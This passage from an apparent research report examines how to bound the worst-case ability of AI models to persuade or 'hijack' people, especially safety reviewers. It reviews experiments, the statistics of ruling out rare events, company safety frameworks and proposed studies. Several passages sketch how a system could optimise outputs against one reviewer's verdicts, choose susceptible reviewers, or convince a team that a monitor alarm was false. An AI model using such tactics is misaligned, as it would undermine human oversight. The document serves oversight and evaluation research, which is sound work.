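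The calculation may overstate what a search could achieve, because the correlations that Shen and colleagues measured compare different people in different conversations, and predicting which of a million messages would work best on one person may be harder. It may also understate it, because a real search need not draw messages at random. It could improve each draft in small steps, as the picture experiments do, and a few messages with enormous effects would not fit a bell curve. But the training data of a model trained on ordinary conversations probably contains no such messages, so the model would have no basis for recognizing one.

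A search that uses a reader's real feedback doesn't need an accurate model of that reader, but collecting the feedback takes time. A reviewer who gives 50 verdicts a day for 200 working days produces 10,000 verdicts, more feedback than any of these researchers had from one person. If the developers also train the system on those verdicts, the training becomes a search for outputs that this reviewer will approve. Each trial would still have to look like ordinary work, and the system could learn only from differences in the verdicts. It might therefore learn what makes this reviewer approve doubtful work long before it found anything that changed what the reviewer wanted.

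## Why the worst case has not been measured

Experiments that search for misleading inputs give lower limits on how far an input can push people. An upper limit is much harder to establish, partly for statistical reasons and partly because researchers are restricted in what they may do to participants.

### How many readers a message moved

Suppose 30% of a control group support a policy, compared with 40% of people who read a message about it. It is tempting to conclude that the message persuaded one reader in ten. It may have persuaded as many as four in ten, because the trial shows only the difference between the people the message won over and the people it put off. Two very different populations would produce exactly these results:

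| Type of reader | Fewest people persuaded | Most people persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the policy with or without the message | 30% | 0% |
| Opposes it with or without the message | 60% | 30% |
| Supports it only after reading the message | 10% | 40% |
| Supports it only without the message | 0% | 30% |

A larger sample would not distinguish the two populations, since both would produce 30% and 40%. The last column is far-fetched because it requires the message to turn every existing supporter against the policy, but some backlash is realistic. Working America's flyers in North Carolina seemed to move Black and white voters in opposite directions, so researchers can't assume that a message pushes nobody away.

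Opinion scales have the same problem. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points in both groups, the standard deviation of the message's effects on individuals could be anywhere from 0, if everyone moved equally, to 50, if the message turned the strongest opponents into the strongest supporters and vice versa.

Asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation measures how much each person's answer changed, but that change partly reflects careless answers and ordinary drift. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, in which a chatbot with a hidden aim gave everyday advice, the median change was near zero and the standard deviation was about 22 points. One person's data don't show whether their opinion really moved a long way or they were careless with the slider.

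### Ruling out rare events

If an attempt to hijack a reader succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, that is about 5%. A researcher who sees no successes in 300 attempts can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. In general, this upper limit is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million attempts.

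The largest programme of research on AI persuasion is far smaller than that. *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?* (Hackenburg, 2026) describes experiments with over 100,000 participants. Even if none of them was hijacked, the upper limit on the rate would be about one in 33,000. That limit would apply only to conversations like the ones tested. The experiments also mostly measured opinions, which would not necessarily reveal a change in someone's goals.

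A hijacking rate of one in a million outputs could matter. An overseer who reads 10,000 outputs a year would face a 1% annual chance of being hijacked, and a company with 1,000 such overseers could expect ten cases a year. Nobody could establish such a rate for one overseer, because it would take 3 million attempts, or 300 years at 50 attempts a day for 200 working days a year. Researchers could pool attempts on many people, but the result would apply to a particular overseer only if that person was no easier to hijack than the rest.

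### What a longer search would find

The strength of the best message depends on how common very strong messages are. Suppose the effects of possible messages average 1 point on a 0–100 scale. They might follow a bell curve with an SD of 1 point, or a Pareto law, in which a few effects are far larger than the rest. With a Pareto exponent of 2, the share of messages with an effect above x points is (0.5/x)² for any x above 0.5, so doubling x cuts that share to a quarter. The table shows the expected effect of the best message in each case.

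| Messages tried | Best under the bell curve (points) | Best under the Pareto law (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 89 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.9 | 886 |

With ten messages, almost no experiment could tell whether message effects follow a bell curve or a Pareto distribution. Going from 1,000 messages to a million adds less than 2 points to the largest effect under the bell curve, but multiplies it by 32 under the Pareto distribution, to 886 points. That is impossible on a 100-point scale, so a real Pareto pattern would have to break down somewhere, and the claim that text can reliably control people depends on where.

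No study has settled which shape is right. The effects of the political advertisements in Swayable's collection varied by about half their average, which is somewhat less than this Pareto law would usually produce in a collection of that size. So the effects of professional advertisements probably don't have such a heavy tail. But similar people with similar ideas made all of these advertisements, and a computer search could try different kinds of messages.

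Neither curve covers the possibility that a very rare text could control its reader. If one text in a trillion could do so and all the others were ordinary, every experiment so far would have come out the same.

### A chosen reader and a persuader who searches

Most trials recruit whoever signs up and test messages that someone thought reasonable. Their results may not carry over to other groups of people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Outcomes differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between Indian participants and British or American ones. No trial has sampled a safety team at a single company, which is a much narrower group than the population of a country.

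A persuader may also be able to choose its reader. Suppose 5% of reviewers are susceptible to some text, and a system can send its work to any of 30 reviewers. The chance that at least one is susceptible is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The system would still have to find out who is susceptible, but it could learn this gradually from the reviewers' verdicts.

Ordinary testing can also miss a weakness entirely. KataGo's games against people did not reveal one that researchers later exposed by training an opponent to beat it. Persuasion experiments are mostly like those games. Adding participants makes the average more precise, but it doesn't make the persuader search any harder for text that works.

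### What researchers may do, and to whom

Researchers cannot ethically run the most informative experiment, which would induce real harm in people. Akbulut and colleagues write that doing so is not defensible, so they used outcomes that only appeared slightly harmful. Shen and colleagues also avoided extreme or high-stakes harms, and warn that their results may therefore underestimate manipulation in more serious settings.

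According to Akbulut and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Ethical experiments can't cause such harm, so researchers can't use them to directly observe what the law forbids. Regulators will have to infer the harm from milder experiments or from what happened to real victims.

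Ethics rules also make lasting effects hard to study. Researchers who deceive participants normally tell them the truth as soon as the session ends. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure everyone understood. This is the right thing to do, but it is meant to remove the false beliefs whose persistence researchers might want to measure.

Most sessions are also short. Shen and colleagues' participants exchanged 5 to 10 rounds of messages with the chatbot in a single session, and nobody followed up to see whether the change had lasted. A smaller problem is that people who consent to a study know they are in one, which may make them more careful or more obliging than usual. The secret Reddit experiment avoided this by not asking for consent, but its researchers then had to agree not to publish.

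Hardly anyone has tested persuasion on the people whose judgment matters most for AI oversight. Hackenburg's programme used increasingly elite people, up to world-championship debaters, as rival persuaders rather than as targets of persuasion. Experts are expensive, while an online survey company can supply 1,000 members of the public within days.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a review task that such an experiment could copy. Automated monitors watch the company's most capable models for signs such as unauthorized access. If they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert its safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default is good because a system that only confused its reviewers would still be paused.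 To keep running, it would have to convince them that the alarm was false, and no published trial measures how often a model could do that to people with this training.

### Harmless stand-ins for harm

Akbulut and colleagues had a Gemini model argue for one side of a public policy, one of two invented investment funds, or one of two invented food supplements. For some participants, they instructed the model to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For others, they gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could make a small commitment, such as signing a petition or giving part of a $3 bonus to a fictitious civic group.

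The chatbot generally changed more beliefs than the cards on policy and investment, but the results on supplements were mixed. The explicit instructions made the model much more manipulative. On public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of the listed techniques, compared with 8.8% without those instructions. Yet the two versions changed beliefs about equally on that topic, which fits Shen and colleagues' finding that manipulative wording was not correlated with how far beliefs moved.

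It is hard to know how well results from a $3 decision apply to a serious one. People may take less care when little is at stake, in which case the experiment overstates how easily a model could sway them on serious decisions. Participants also had to stay in the same browser window so they couldn't discover that the civic groups were invented, whereas an overseer can usually look things up. On the other hand, the model could not use the pressures that might matter most, such as real fear, months of trust or a threat to someone's career.

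### Persuading models instead of people

Some laboratories use language models as the targets, because a model can't be harmed the way a person can and a thousand conversations cost very little. In February 2026 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published such a test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues). Each of ten recent models tried to change another model's attitude, and then to manipulate its vote.

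| Persuader | Changed the other model's attitude | Manipulated its vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.6% | 65.3% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 82.2% | 94.4% |

These rates don't transfer to people. The attitude test counted any shift in the intended direction as a success, so a tiny concession counted as much as a reversal. The targets were also unusually compliant, which Liu and colleagues attribute to developers training models to please users. When they trained a target on 9,566 records of human behaviour, its shifts in opinion fell by up to 62%. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, about half of the human participants barely changed their views.

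The ranking of persuaders is not reliable either. Doubao came last among the ten models at changing attitudes and first at manipulating votes. Moore and colleagues also found that changing the simulated listener changed which models looked most persuasive. A developer could still use these tests as a cheap early warning, such as when a new model persuades the same simulated listener far more often than the old one did. The developer would then have to test both models on people to find out whether the difference was real.

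### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Several AI companies publish frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and commit the companies to precautions if a model acquires one. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI had also said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025).

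OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would track risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It did not say which of these criteria persuasion failed. It said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

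There is a reasonable case for dropping the category, since influence on an electorate is gradual and other people can answer it. But the criteria fit the overseer's case badly, because one mistaken approval can do damage at once. Requiring a risk to be measurable also has a circular effect. The worst case is hard to measure partly because few people have tried, and a company that drops the category has less reason to try.

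As of September 2026, OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version of its framework. In August it had promised to develop the framework further, but the announcement covered monitoring, alignment and security and did not mention persuasion. In October it revised the Model Spec. The new version names "human agency" as one of five core values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and adds principles on people's ability to understand, choose and act, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. It describes how models should behave, so even full compliance would not show how far they are capable of pushing someone.

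Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls the threshold exploratory and the research behind it nascent. It recommends only moderate security for such a model because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

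Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model was better at manipulation than a baseline without AI but not significantly better than earlier models, and that it had not reached the threshold for a closer assessment. The evidence came from experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues, so the finding is about average effects on online volunteers.

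The threshold is also about people who misuse a model to cause large-scale harm. A model that manipulates its own overseers would come under the framework's separate part on misalignment. There the company uses computer tasks to test whether a model understands its situation and can evade monitoring. Neither set of tests measures whether a model could persuade a trained reviewer to approve something.

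### Studies that researchers could run

A researcher could test hijacking safely by paying people not to do something harmless. For example, participants could promise never to type a certain word into a box, and lose a $1,000 bonus if they did. A model would then have 20 hours over several weeks to get them to type it. It could use what it had learned from earlier sessions and from other participants, but could not offer real money or make threats. Participants would know all this in advance. This resembles the AI-box games, but the gatekeepers would have something to lose, and the researchers would report every game.

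The participants should be people who do this sort of work, such as software reviewers or safety auditors. Hiring 300 of them at $100 an hour, and paying the full bonus to everyone who held out, would cost at most $900,000. If none gave in, the researchers could say that fewer than about 1% of similar people would give in to that model with that much time. With only 30 participants, the upper limit would be about 10%.

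The same people could also review programs with planted flaws and lose money for each one they approved. Half of the programs, chosen at random, would come with the model's explanation. The word test would measure whether the model could make people act against a clear aim. The programs would measure whether it could mislead them about how to pursue one, which it might do well even if it failed the word test completely.

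Persuasion researchers could publish the extremes of their results as well as the averages. If 7% of people who talked with a chatbot moved at least 40 points, compared with 2% of those who had a neutral chat, the chatbot must have caused a shift of that size in at least 5%. Costello and colleagues' 2026 study of chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories reported the share for the chatbot but not for the neutral chat. Researchers could also ask the people who moved furthest to return for conversations on new subjects. Those who had answered carelessly would probably look ordinary the second time, while the truly susceptible would move a long way again.

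Repeated sessions with one person would make it possible to estimate the effect on that person. Suppose someone's answers vary by an SD of 10 points for no particular reason. After 20 persuasive conversations and 20 neutral ones, each on a different issue, a researcher would know the average effect on that person to within about 6 points. Such estimates would show how much individuals differ, which ordinary trials can't, but they would not measure the worst case.

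To learn the shape of the tail, researchers would need a different experiment that varies how many drafts the persuader chooses from. One group would receive the best of 100 drafts and another the best of 10,000. If the figures in the table above are right, the two groups would differ by about 1.3 points under the bell curve, and detecting that would take around 4,200 people per group. Under the Pareto law, the gap would be large enough to detect with a few dozen people. *Levers* already provides one measurement of how persuasion changes with search, since choosing among at least 12 drafts at each turn added 2.3 points for open models.

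A flat curve could mean that people are hard to persuade, or that the program meant to pick the best draft chose poorly. Running the same search against a model target would help distinguish these explanations, because researchers could test every draft on the model and check whether the program had picked well. This would be a better use of simulated listeners than reporting how often they give in.

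Long, adaptive attempts at manipulation carry some risk even when the target action is trivial. Given the reports of delusions after long chatbot conversations, researchers should exclude people with a history of psychosis or mania, limit the hours per day, have a clinician read the transcripts during the study, and contact participants again months later. They could also publish the success rate at each level of search effort, which other researchers need, while keeping any unusually effective texts private because attackers could use them.
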